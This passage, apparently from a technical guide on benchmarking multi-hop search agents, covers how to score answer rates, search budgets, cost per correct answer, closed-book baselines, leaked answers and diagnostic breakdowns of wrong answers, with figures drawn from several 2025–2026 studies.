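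**Widening** the reference to accept more answers also needs only a regrade, and it suits questions with a short, complete list of valid answers. It can only raise scores, so mistakes are hard to notice, and a wrongly widened reference accepts a wrong answer in every later run. When Zhang reviewed 208 questions marked as unanswerable to see whether "none" or "0" should also count, only 14 qualified. One bad candidate passed two rounds of human review before an automatic check caught it. A similar safeguard for the multi-hop datasets is to require a named passage for every added answer and have a program confirm that the answer appears in it. Whether the reference accepts an answer should not depend on how often agents give it.

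Outdated reference answers need a date as well as a correction. With a fixed corpus, the right reference is the answer that was true when the corpus was made, even if it no longer is. With live search, the builder can store each answer with the period in which it was valid and grade each run against the answer valid that day. If only a few questions are affected, dropping them is simpler. Tao and colleagues removed two questions with outdated values when they adapted FRAMES, another multi-hop dataset.

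As with any change to the grading, a report should give the original score next to the corrected one. If the corrections raise one agent's score much more than another's, it is worth reading each of that agent's newly accepted answers to see whether the audit favoured it or the old references had penalised it.

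## Scoring repeated search: budgets, missing answers and cost

An agent gets no credit for a question it never answers, even when the reference answers are perfect. Accuracy counts running out of turns the same as giving a wrong answer, although a better stopping rule may be enough to fix the first problem.

### Answering well and finishing

Accuracy is the product of the answer rate (the share of episodes with a readable answer) and the accuracy on the questions the agent did answer:

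```
accuracy = answer rate × accuracy among answered questions

Agent A:   95% × 42% = 39.9%
Agent B:   78% × 48% = 37.4%
```

Agent B may be the better searcher with a fixable habit of not finishing, but we can't conclude that from the 48%, because the two agents left different questions unanswered and an agent is most likely to run out of turns on hard ones. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and an agent gets 70% of the easy ones and 14% of the hard ones right. If it answers everything, it scores 42%. If it stops finishing half of the hard questions, its overall score falls to 38.5%, but its accuracy among answered questions rises to 51% even though none of its answers improved.

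B left 22% of the questions blank and would need to get 11% of those right to catch up with A. A builder can check whether it would by forcing an answer on the last turn. Two of the small agents that Jayadas and colleagues trained give a rough idea of what to expect. One answered 98.2% of questions and the other 89.3%, but their exact-match scores differed by only 0.9 points. If the two did equally well otherwise, the extra answers were right about one time in ten, which would leave A and B roughly level.

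### Three agents that differed mostly in finishing

Jayadas and colleagues trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model with each of three rewards, from strict to lenient, and ran each version three times. On the four multi-hop datasets, the share of episodes that hit the turn limit or ended without a readable answer was 22.8% for the strictest reward, 12.7% for the middle one and 5.0% for the most lenient. The answer rates in this table follow directly from those figures. The other two columns are calculated from the scores they publish for each dataset, assuming that both sets of figures come from the same checkpoints.

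| Reward in training | Answer rate (%) | Exact match among answered (%) | Exact match overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 77.2 | 32.0 | 24.7 |
| Token F1 | 87.3 | 31.5 | 27.5 |
| Token F1, with a little credit for correct format | 95.0 | 29.6 | 28.2 |

The order in the third column is the reverse of the order in the fourth. The order is also reversed among episodes completed with exactly two searches, where all three versions did best. The version trained with the strictest reward scored 38.6% on these, compared with 37.8% and 34.1% for the others. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that the agents trained on exact match did worse overall because they often failed to finish, and that their answers were no worse. This is probably right, although they acknowledge that each version completed a different set of questions, so the strict version's questions may have been easier.

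Some newer models also fail to finish. *Wikidata Search Traces* (2026) tests agents on a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts. GLM-5.3-flash hit its turn or cost limit in 16 multi-hop runs and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite in 20. The model gpt-6-luna always answered but got 9 multi-hop questions right, compared with 20 for Qwen3.8-27B, which ended 8 of its runs with an empty reply.

### Drawing accuracy against a search budget

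A single score also doesn't show how much searching an agent needed. A budget curve does, by plotting accuracy at several search limits. McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, measured budget curves for six models on about 500 HotpotQA questions, using a judge model to grade the answers. They told the agent how many searches it had left and removed the search tool when none remained, so it had to answer.

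| Model (% right on HotpotQA) | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | No search limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 70.2 | 86.1 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.4 | 74.3 | 78.2 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 61.0 | 72.0 | 80.5 | 77.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.4 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 48.2 | 68.3 | 69.4 | 64.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 49.7 | 61.0 | 63.4 | 65.3 |

The second search adds between 8 and 25 points, as expected on two-hop questions, and the third usually adds much less. Three of the models do worse with no search limit than with three searches. This may be because the agents also had a limit of 16,000 tokens, which an agent that keeps searching can reach before it answers. With unlimited searches, cutting the token limit to 4,000 lowered the scores of the five models tested by 23 to 33 points.

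*SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) reports the same interaction. Raising the search limit from three to six while keeping the token limit at 8,192 increased the share of episodes that ran out of tokens by 2.5 percentage points. Doubling the token limit removed the increase. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a budget as a pair of limits on tool calls and output tokens, and compares methods at four budget levels.

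To draw a useful curve:

1. Use the same questions, corpus, retriever and grader at every limit.
2. Start at zero searches, so the curve shows what the model already knows.
3. Give the agent enough tokens to use all the searches it is allowed.
4. Force an answer when the searches run out, or plot the answer rate as a second line.
5. Report the average number of searches and tokens the agent actually used at each limit.

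As long as the prompt doesn't state the limit and answers aren't forced, the log of one long run can supply every point.

In the DetouR experiments, Chen and colleagues allowed IRCoT, ReAct and Search-R1 five follow-up searches each, but Search-R1 received the top three passages from each search and ReAct the top five. A fair comparison of search strategies would also keep the number of passages per search the same, unless the aim is to test each agent as its designers built it.

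### Why long episodes score worse

One shortcut is to group the episodes from a single run by number of searches and compare accuracy across the groups. Jayadas and colleagues did this and found that accuracy peaked at two searches for every reward and dataset. *Search-P1* (2026) similarly reports that successful multi-hop episodes were concentrated at two searches, while failed ones were more likely to have three or more.

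Agents search more when a question is hard, so neither result shows that a third search does harm. Suppose an agent answers easy questions after two searches and gets 60% right. On hard questions it searches four times and gets 20% right, but it would have got only 10% right if it had stopped after two. Accuracy is then 60% on questions with two searches and 20% on questions with four, even though the extra searches doubled the agent's accuracy on the hard questions.

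Missing answers make the drop look steeper. An agent that never stops searching gives no answer, so it scores zero by definition, and it falls in the group with the most searches. In the experiments by Jayadas and colleagues, that group contained 22.0% of the strictest version's episodes.

### Testing the value of one more search

A better test holds the question and everything the agent has read so far constant. The builder saves an episode at a point where the agent could either search or answer, and makes two copies. In one, the agent must answer from what it has, and in the other it may search again first. The builder runs each copy several times, and the difference in success rates is the value of further search for that question.

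SearchHorizonBench consists of such pairs, made mostly from HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions. On a question about Leonard Nathan's birthplace, the agent answered correctly in one of four runs without further search and in all four with it. Ning and colleagues allow up to three more searches and cache the results.

On 400 questions, allowing search raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6% and average token use from 1,069 to 6,829. The low token count without search suggests that 69.4% is a closed-book score. If so, the model answered more than two-thirds of the questions correctly from memory, which limited how much search could add.

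The gain from search varies widely between questions. On a larger set of 1,632 questions, it averaged 5.7 points, with a standard deviation of 21.4. Most of the raw variation in such data is noise. If an agent is right half the time with or without search, the difference between two averages of four runs has a standard deviation of 35 points by chance alone. The 21.4 figure excludes this noise, which Ning and colleagues remove by estimating the squared gain using only products of different runs.

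They then tried to predict which questions would benefit. A language model forecast the agent's chance of success with and without search, and they corrected the forecasts using results from 120 earlier questions. The forecasts predicted reasonably well which questions the agent would get right, but explained essentially none of the variation in gains. The best simple predictor, based on the dataset and number of hops, explained about 1.5%. Training on up to 1,100 questions from the same set-up didn't help much.

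A question's difficulty is a poor guide to whether another search will help, because the agent may lack a fact that a search can find, or it may have all the facts and combine them badly. A plausible stopping rule had this problem. The agent wrote two answers without searching and searched only if they disagreed. Compared with always allowing search, the rule saved 3,451 tokens per question, but the two draft answers used 2,210 and accuracy fell by 1.9 points.

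Ning and colleagues tested fairly simple predictors, so better ones may exist. Their questions were also heavily screened, and only 32 of the 1,632 had four hops, where a further search should matter most. Anyone building a different agent should measure the gain again, especially if that agent has less built-in knowledge.

### Agents that barely repeat their searches

Some agents trained to search repeatedly rarely do so. In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that a 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 model averaged only 1.1 to 1.2 searches on questions that ask for a scientific paper. If it searched at least once per question, it searched again on at most a fifth of them. The questions required the agent to combine several clues, though they didn't come from the four datasets.

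Similarly, on the multi-hop datasets, Xu and colleagues found that their 3-billion-parameter agents always searched exactly once under all three training algorithms. The best of them still scored 31.7% exact match on HotpotQA. A score in that range is therefore no evidence that an agent can follow a chain of searches. Raising the search limit will not change the score of an agent that always searches once.

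Searching more doesn't necessarily mean searching better. In *Search-E1* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter agent's exact match rose by 2.5 points during training, while its average number of searches rose only from 2.03 to 2.12. The share of searches that returned the reference answer rose from 49.1% to 54.3%, so better queries probably explain most of the gain. Some searches are also wasted. *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) found that a Search-R1 agent repeated an identical query on 262 of 3,610 questions.

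An average of two searches per episode could mean two searches in every episode, or one in most and ten in a few. A report should therefore give the share of episodes with zero, one, two, and three or more searches. It should also count repeated queries separately.

### What an extra right answer costs

Two agents with equal accuracy can differ a lot in how many searches they run. Xu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with two algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE. Both agents averaged 52.0% on three single-hop datasets, but the PPO agent used 1.96 searches per question and the REINFORCE agent used 1.02.

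Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, combine cost and accuracy in one figure, tokens per correctness:

```
cost of a question     = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches
tokens per correctness = total cost / number of correct responses
```

The weights reflect typical prices for models and search services. The search weight of 500 is too high for builders who run their own retriever, since a local search costs almost nothing.

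This figure is useful for comparing agents with similar accuracy, but on its own it favours cheap, weak ones. The SearchHorizonBench results show why. Counting all tokens equally, the agent used about 1,500 tokens per right answer without search and 9,300 with it, so search looks six times worse. But someone who wants higher accuracy needs to know the price of each additional right answer:

```
(6,829 − 1,069) / (0.7356 − 0.6938) = about 138,000 tokens
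```

At a dollar per million tokens, each additional right answer costs 14 cents in tokens. Searching is worth it for anyone who values another right answer at more than 14 cents plus any search fees.

The number of searches can be a poor measure of cost. In *Wikidata Search Traces*, gpt-6-luna averaged 13 calls to the knowledge graph per multi-hop run with an ordinary agent loop, and 15,575 when a different program managed its calls. Its token use was similar in both cases, at 65,726 and 75,255. A cost comparison needs to report searches, tokens read, tokens written and waiting time separately.

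### Credit for declining to answer

Exact match gives 0 for a wrong answer, a missing answer and "I don't know". Guessing can raise an agent's score but never lower it, so the score doesn't measure whether the agent recognises when its searches have failed.

Xie and colleagues tested this with 1,188 questions, half of which have no proper answer. Some of these ask about the future (who won the 2030 World Cup), some rest on a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay), and some leave out essential information, such as which Georgia they mean. Across nine models, search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. With both halves weighted equally, the overall gain was about three points, and the number of tokens used per correct response doubled.

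A builder who wants to give credit for declining can subtract a penalty *w* for each wrong answer:

```
score = share right − w × share wrong
```

An agent then gains from answering only if its chance of being right is above *w* / (1 + *w*), which is 20% for a penalty of *w* = 0.25. Agent A from the start of this section answered 55.1% of the questions wrongly and agent B 40.6%, so with this penalty A scores 26.1 points and B 27.3. B scores higher than A whenever *w* is above about 0.17.

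This is only fair if B chose not to answer. An agent that timed out did not make that choice, and its user still paid for the search. The grader should record an explicit refusal separately from a timeout or an unreadable answer, and the prompt has to state the penalty.

The four multi-hop datasets are a poor test of declining to answer because they are supposed to contain only answerable questions. One way to adapt them is to remove the supporting passages from the corpus for questions that the model cannot answer closed-book. A good agent should then decline, unless another article contains the same facts.

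### One attempt or several

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can answer a question correctly in one episode and wrongly in the next. Papers that run several episodes per question combine them in different ways, and the choice can triple the score. Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepDive*, measured this on 266 questions from BrowseComp, the web-research test, with up to eight attempts per question:

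| How the attempts count | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 12.0 |
| The most common answer | 18.8 |
| The answer from the attempt with the fewest tool calls | 24.8 |
| Right if any of the eight attempts is right | 37.6 |

A user could get only the first three scores, because picking the right answer out of eight requires already knowing it. The second and third are legitimate methods, but they cost about eight times as much as one attempt, so a fair comparison gives the rival agent the same total budget. Lu and colleagues proposed the fewest-calls rule after looking at these attempts, so it may work less well on new questions.

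The success of that rule doesn't show that long searches do harm, even though the rule compares attempts at the same question. An attempt may be long because its early searches failed, so we don't know what would have happened if the agent had stopped sooner.

The last row is useful for training because it shows how many questions the agent can sometimes solve. If every question had the same 12% chance of success, eight attempts would solve 64% of them. The actual figure is 37.6%, so the agent's successes are concentrated on a minority of questions, and more attempts would do little for many of the others.

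Scoring an agent by its best attempt out of several would be misleading on 2WikiMultiHopQA, because many of the answers are yes or no. An agent that guesses at random on a yes/no question has a 99.6% chance of being right at least once in eight tries. Averaging over all attempts avoids this problem. The average estimates the same quantity as a single attempt but with less noise, so it is the best main score for an agent that will get only one try.

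## Tracing right and wrong answers back to the search

Two agents can get the same score on HotpotQA even if one found its answers by searching and the other remembered most of them. Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret, because an agent scores 0 whether the corpus lacked a passage it needed or the model misread one. To tell these cases apart, a builder needs a few extra runs to check where the right answers came from and a complete log to see what caused the wrong ones.

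### Right answers that did not come from the search

An agent can give the right answer without completing the chain of searches a question was meant to require. A model asked about the singer behind Curious may have learned in training that Britney Spears comes from McComb, in which case its searches made no difference. With live search, the agent may open a web page that publishes the dataset and copy the answer. It can also guess correctly on yes-or-no questions, and some questions contain shortcuts, such as HotpotQA's redundant clues, that let it find the answer with one search.

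Agents can also learn to guess well. The agent that stopped searching but still scored 20.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA was one of three small models that Han and colleagues trained with the same method. The other two also stopped searching and scored 20.5% and 20.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only 12.4% and 9.2% on HotpotQA. Models ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters are unlikely to have memorized the same number of facts, so they had probably learned which answers are common in 2WikiMultiHopQA. All three even scored 10% to 16% on Antileak-m, a test whose questions are newer than the models' training data.

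### How well models do without searching

The simplest control is a closed-book run, in which the model answers the same questions without a search tool. The scores below come from Han and colleagues; Kumar, Wu and Suley's *Knowing When to Ask* (2026); and Wei, Huang and colleagues' *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026).

| Model and grading (% right, no search) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
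|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact match | 5.9 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exact match | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, right at least once in five tries | 24 | 43 | 7 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini, judge model | 34.2 | 28.6 | 10.1 | Not tested |

MuSiQue is the hardest of the four datasets to answer from memory, so a right answer on it is better evidence of a successful search. Guessing could account for up to 30 of the 43 percentage points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, because the dataset has many yes/no questions and five random guesses at one include the right answer 97% of the time.

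These are small or older models, and current large ones can probably answer much more from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six recent models on BrowseComp, whose questions are far harder than HotpotQA's. With no tools and four attempts per question, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once, and the others roughly 20% to 26%. Each model should therefore be tested closed-book separately, because an older model's score doesn't predict a newer one's.

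It also helps to run both the trained agent and the model it started from closed-book. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 4.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA before training and 24.4% after reinforcement learning with a large budget, but according to the training logs, it had stopped searching by then. Comparing only those two scores would wrongly credit search with the 20-point gain.

A run with a single search adds a second baseline. Wei and colleagues published all three scores for GPT-4o-mini on the same 1,000 questions per dataset, graded by a judge model:

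| Set-up (% right) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 34.2 | 28.6 | 10.1 |
| One search, five passages | 56.8 | 45.3 | 29.0 |
| Agent that searches repeatedly (A-RAG) | 78.6 | 59.8 | 44.9 |

Repeated search can account for at most 22 of the agent's 79 points on HotpotQA. The true figure may be lower, since A-RAG also has a keyword search and a tool for reading whole chunks of text.

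### Pairing the runs question by question

The builder needs a paired table to see whether the model got the same questions right in both runs, because totals don't show this. The row and column totals here are the HotpotQA results above, out of 1,000 questions. The four inner numbers are invented, assuming the agent still got 90% of the questions that the model had answered correctly closed-book.

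| | Right with search | Wrong with search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 308 | 34 | 342 |
| Wrong closed-book | 478 | 180 | 658 |
| Total | 786 | 214 | 1,000 |

Search could explain the agent's right answers on the 478 questions, which make up about 61% of all its right answers. Without pairing, we could only tell from the totals that this number is between 444 and 658. The model didn't need to search to answer the other 308 questions, although it may still have read the answer in a passage.

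The 34 questions that search turned from right to wrong are worth reading one by one, and other experiments can produce many more. Kumar and colleagues took about 370 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly at least once in five closed-book tries. When they made the untrained model search every time, it got only 72.4% of these right. Some of the loss is due to chance, because one success in five may have been a guess. Repeating the runs with and without search several times and comparing success rates for each question would separate chance from harm caused by search.

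### Blocking pages and using newer questions

With live search, the builder should also check for leaked answers by searching the logged results for pages that contain a question word for word. The builder can then block those pages and rerun the affected questions. If many right answers disappear, the agent was getting them from online copies of the dataset.

Blocking the supporting documents instead tests whether the agent depends on them. *LiveBrowseComp* did this on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed corpus of about 100,000 documents. Counting a question as right if any of four attempts succeeded, the six models averaged 26.1% closed-book, but 6.2% when they could search the corpus without its supporting documents. The models could answer many of the questions from memory, but the misleading documents that remained drew them away from those answers. A run with blocked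 evidence can therefore understate this ability, so it can't replace a closed-book run.

*LiveBrowseComp* also used the logs from BrowseComp-Plus to trace where models' queries came from. For every model it traced, more than half of the queries started from information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. A builder can make the same check by looking for each query's key name in the earlier results.

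Models lose most of the benefit of memory when questions are newer. *LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before it was built, and every model tested scored below 2% without search. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed similar effort on both.

Filtering an existing dataset takes less work. *RECON* (2026), a test of agents' memory over long documents, flags a question if at least two of three language models answer it correctly without the documents. The models are allowed to decline to answer, which reduces lucky guesses. This kind of filter must be rerun as models improve. A low closed-book score on the remaining questions proves little, because the filter has already removed the questions that models could answer closed-book.

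### REALHOP: renaming the entities

Tao and colleagues changed the questions themselves. In REALHOP, published in September 2026, they first measured how much existing datasets depend on their marked evidence. They supplied three current models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max) with each question and its passages, then removed the evidence for one hop at a time. Their measure, the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR), covers only questions that the model answered correctly with everything supplied:

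```
BNR = average over those questions of
      removals that made the answer wrong / removals tried
```

If a model answers a three-hop question correctly and only one of the three removals makes it fail, the question counts as one third. The control removes unrelated text of similar length.

| Average of three models (%) | All passages | Unrelated text removed | Evidence for one hop removed | BNR |
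|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |

Even on MuSiQue, a dataset designed to prevent shortcuts, a model that answered a question correctly usually still did so after a fact it was supposed to need was removed.

They then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions in three steps. First, they replaced the names with ones no model can remember. In their example, a man called Alan Reed, a manuscript called River Notes and the North Museum become Evan Hale, Winter Letters and the Harbor Museum. Next, they split some facts into several pieces that the model has to combine. Finally, they added complete false trails. Evan's son wrote Winter Letters, which is in the Harbor Museum, but his nephew wrote Cedar Pages, which is in the West Museum. A model that looks only for a manuscript in a museum now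 has two candidates and must work out which relative the question refers to.

On the rebuilt questions, the BNR rose to 94.4%. The models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% correctly when given all the passages, so the questions remained answerable. The gap between the best and worst models widened from 2.6 points to 15.0.

A smaller test on 73 questions helps separate memory from shortcuts. The BNR was 23.3% for the original questions, 57.9% after the renaming and rewriting, and 91.3% after the false trails were added. With invented names, the models could no longer recall the answer, yet they still answered correctly in about two-fifths of the removals, probably by choosing the only candidate of the right type. Renaming alone therefore does not force a model to follow the chain.

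The 94.4% is slightly inflated, because removing unrelated text also made 7% to 10% of right answers wrong on the rebuilt questions. Since Tao and colleagues supplied the passages, REALHOP tests reading rather than search. A builder could turn it into a good search test by adding the rewritten passages to the corpus and letting an agent look for them, and the agent's memory would help very little.

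### Five kinds of wrong answer

Wrong answers differ mainly in where the evidence got lost. Wei and colleagues use the question of who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper The North Star. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, and the reference answer is Helen Pitts Douglass. (She was his second wife, so the question has another valid answer too.) An agent could fail in any of these ways:

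| Failure | What it would look like here |
|---|---|
| Passage absent | No article in the corpus mentions Douglass's marriage |
| Never queried for | The agent mistakes a contributor, William Cooper Nell, for the publisher and searches for Nell's wife |
| Returned but unread | The article on Douglass is in the results, but the agent doesn't open it or the environment cuts off the key sentence |
| Misread or wrongly combined | The agent reads the right passages and answers "Frederick Douglass" |
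| Not delivered | The agent finds the right name but keeps searching until its turns run out |

The second row describes a real episode, in which A-RAG never got back to Douglass.

### Measuring how much evidence the agent found

Supporting-passage recall is the usual way to check the search. Nahid and Rafiei (2025), in *PRISM*, define it together with precision:

```
recall    = supporting passages retrieved / supporting passages marked
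precision = supporting passages retrieved / all passages retrieved
```

For a search agent, recall and precision should be based on the passages from all the searches in an episode, as in Han and colleagues' work. If three searches retrieve nine different passages, including one of the two marked passages, recall is 50% and precision is 11%.

Average recall can hide incomplete chains. On two-hop questions, an average of 80% could mean that the agent found both passages for 60% of the questions and only one for the rest. It is more useful to report the share of questions for which the agent found every passage, as the DetouR experiments do. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) uses a looser definition of recall, which requires only one marked page. One of its agents reached 95.2% recall on MuSiQue but only 26.1% exact match. That gap is weak evidence of how well the model reads, because an agent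 that finds only one of the four pages it needs still counts as a success in the recall figure.

*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) uses the stricter definition. Its results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 questions per dataset divide as follows, with the first row calculated from the other two:

| Outcome (% of questions) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.3 | 60.2 | 40.7 |
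| No match, some evidence never read | 17.1 | 3.0 | 37.3 |
| No match, all evidence read | 28.6 | 36.8 | 22.0 |

Search is the larger problem on MuSiQue, while a better retriever could hardly help on 2WikiMultiHopQA. *SupportChain* (2026) likewise found that most wrong answers on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA came after the model had received all the marked passages. Some answers in the last row may be right but worded differently from the reference answer, as with the DetouR agents.

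Nahid and Rafiei tested the reader more directly by giving GPT-4o only the supporting evidence. It scored 64.8% exact match on HotpotQA, 61.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 38.8% on MuSiQue. With all the supplied passages, including the irrelevant ones, it scored 44.2%, 43.2% and 19.8%. The irrelevant text lowered the scores by about 20 points, and most of the model's MuSiQue answers would not have matched the reference even with a perfect search. A run like this takes minutes and gives a useful upper bound for any agent built on the same model.

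### Better queries found more evidence but few more answers

When a needed passage is missing from a log, either the retriever could not find it or the agent never asked for it. Wei and colleagues separated these cases by changing only the queries. Their agent, ExecutionRAG, keeps a checklist of sub-questions, writes each query for one that is still open, and answers once none is left or its search budget runs out. They compared it with A-RAG, which uses the same language model, retriever and corpus but has no checklist. These are the causes of the wrong answers on 1,000 MuSiQue questions:

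| Cause | No checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Needed passage never retrieved | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 |
| Agent gave up | 36 | 70 |
| Judge rejected an answer that substring match accepted | 81 | 91 |
| Total | 551 | 533 |

Both agents used the same retriever, so it could also have returned to the first agent any passage that only the second agent found. Even when both agents missed a passage, one good query might have found it.

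Wrong answers with missing evidence fell by 148, but total wrong answers fell by only 18. (The main accuracy results imply that the total fell by 53, a mismatch that Wei and colleagues acknowledge.) With a different retriever, wrong answers with missing evidence fell from 383 to 274, and total wrong answers fell from 577 to 572. Wei and colleagues conclude that the main remaining problem is checking whether the evidence is sufficient.

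The labels exaggerate this shift. If ExecutionRAG marks a sub-question as answered too early, the failure counts as a reasoning error even when a passage is missing. A-RAG has no checklist, so the same mistake counts as missing evidence. If the number of ordinary reasoning errors had stayed at 52, the other 86 would belong in the first row as missing evidence, and the fall would be from 382 to 320. Some of the agents that gave up presumably lacked evidence too. Search probably did improve, but by much less than 148 questions.

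The program that checked the logs found only 87.9% of the marked paragraphs in the corpus, so it may have counted some retrieved passages as missing.

### A hundred errors read by hand

Kumar and colleagues had two people read 100 wrong MuSiQue answers from a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with their method, CARL. The agent searched Wikipedia with BM25, received three passages per query and replaced each set of results with a short note it wrote.

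| Cause | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable query, irrelevant passages | 21 | 17 | 10 | 48 |
| Poor query | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Needed fact left out of the note | 10 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Facts combined wrongly | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Right notes, wrong final answer | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Other | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The two readers agreed on 87 of the 100 labels. The share of errors due to poor queries rises from 4% on two-hop questions to 30% on four-hop ones, as one would expect when each query depends on earlier answers.

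To test whether the retriever was limiting accuracy, one experiment replaced BM25 with a commercial search service and left the agent unchanged. Exact match rose from 30.4% to 45.0%, a gain of 14.6 percentage points. If irrelevant passages caused 48% of all the wrong answers with BM25, they affected about 33% of the questions, so the gain was less than half of that share. A commercial service may also search a larger collection that includes copies of the dataset, so the gain needs the check for leaked answers described above.

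Under these labels, the retriever is responsible for more of the errors than in the results of Wei and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that Kumar's agent searched all of Wikipedia, where far more passages can outrank the right one than in a small pool. But some of the 48 errors may have been query problems, because a reader who calls a query "reasonable" can't know whether a different wording would have worked.

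### Putting the passage in front of the agent

The most direct test is to supply the missing piece and see whether the answer changes. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly did this in November 2026 with two agents on about 25 BrowseComp-Plus questions (*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, 2026). They chose only questions the model had answered wrongly closed-book, which largely rules out memory as the source of correct answers. Each search returned titles and short previews, and the agent had to open a page to read it. In half the episodes, the conversation already contained the model's earlier wrong answer.

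| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Page with the answer listed first, compared with normal search | +22.0 | +10.0 |
| Decisive passage in context, compared with normal search | +57.1 | +26.0 |
| Decisive passage in context, compared with an unhelpful passage | +51.0 | +22.4 |

Listing the page first helped less because the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of those episodes. In a separate 100-question test, returning 20 results per search instead of five raised recall by 8.6 points but accuracy by only 0.5. An environment that inserts passages directly, as Search-R1 does, avoids unopened pages, but truncation can still remove the relevant text.

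Nemotron gained less from the decisive passage because it often failed to answer. In 19 of 51 episodes, it had the passage from the start, searched until its 20 rounds ran out and then returned nothing, even when asked for a final answer without tools. When it gave a readable answer, it was right 21 times out of 26. The grader also rejected some answers because the model had bolded the answer line. Ignoring the bold marks added four right answers.

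An earlier mistake can also make a model misread good evidence. Pagadala and colleagues gave four models the right passages, but no search tool, after a turn in which the assistant had confidently stated a wrong answer. Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points, but none of the other three lost more than two. An agent that writes down a guess before searching might mislead itself in the same way.

### A diagnostic order for wrong answers

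Once the builder has ruled out a grading error and a faulty reference answer, these checks find the first step that went wrong. They start at the end of the episode because the last steps take the least effort to check.

1. **Did the agent submit a readable answer?** If not, record the failure as undelivered and still make the next check, because an agent that had all the evidence needs a different fix from one that was still looking.
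2. **Was every supporting passage in the model's context?** Use the text after truncation. If it was all there, the model misread it or combined it wrongly. Confirm this by giving the model only those passages and no search tool. If it now answers correctly, irrelevant text or an earlier wrong guess probably misled it.
3. **Did the retriever return the passage?** If it did, but the text never reached the model, look at the length limits or at pages the agent didn't open.
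4. **Is the passage in the corpus?** If not, no change to the agent can find it.
5. **Would a better query have found it?** MuSiQue supplies each sub-question with its answer, so the builder can fill in the bridge entity and send "Who married Frederick Douglass?" to the same retriever. If the passage comes back, the agent never asked for it properly. If several such queries fail, the retriever is the likely cause.

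An agent can make errors at more than one step of a question, and fixing the first may only expose the next, as the checklist experiment showed. Before spending weeks improving a component, it makes sense to replace its output with correct output on 50 failed questions and count how many the agent then answers correctly.

### When other passages also contain the answer

All of these checks treat the marked passages as the evidence the agent needed, but those passages cover only one route to each answer. An article about McComb that lists Britney Spears among the people born there would be as good evidence of her birthplace as her own biography. An agent that found that article instead of the biography would have a recall of 50%, even though its answer was well supported.

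Agents often seem to answer correctly without retrieving all the marked evidence. *CORE* (2026) reports that the share of marked evidence agents retrieve on BrowseComp-Plus is much smaller than the share of questions they answer correctly. Memory can't explain this gap for the agent that *CORE* also tested without tools, because it got only 4.58% of the questions right in that test.

*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) provides similar evidence for MuSiQue. Across 6,404 single hops, the search results lacked the marked passage in 30.7% of cases and included the passage but not the needed fact in another 27.3%. That would leave 42% answerable, but the study counts 49.1% as answerable from the retrieved text, most likely because other passages sometimes contained the fact.

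A missing passage is a reason to read the log, but it doesn't prove that the agent guessed, since the agent may have found the same facts in other results. Searching those results for the bridge entity and the reference answer will find many of these cases. Retrieving every passage doesn't prove that the answer came from the search either, since the model may have already known it.

To test whether the agent needed a passage, the builder can remove it from the index and run the question again several times, then do the same with an unrelated passage for comparison. If the answer becomes wrong only when the first passage is missing, the agent depended on it. If the answer stays right, the builder can check the new log for another source and run the question closed-book to see whether the agent remembered the answer.

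## Using the score as a training reward

During training, a model usually has only one number per episode to learn from, the reward. Published results conflict on the best way to calculate it. Exact match came last in two experiments but beat token F1 in a third.

### How one number changes the model

Many search agents learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats these steps for each training question:

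1. The model attempts the question several times. Jayadas and colleagues use five attempts.
2. The grader gives each episode a reward.
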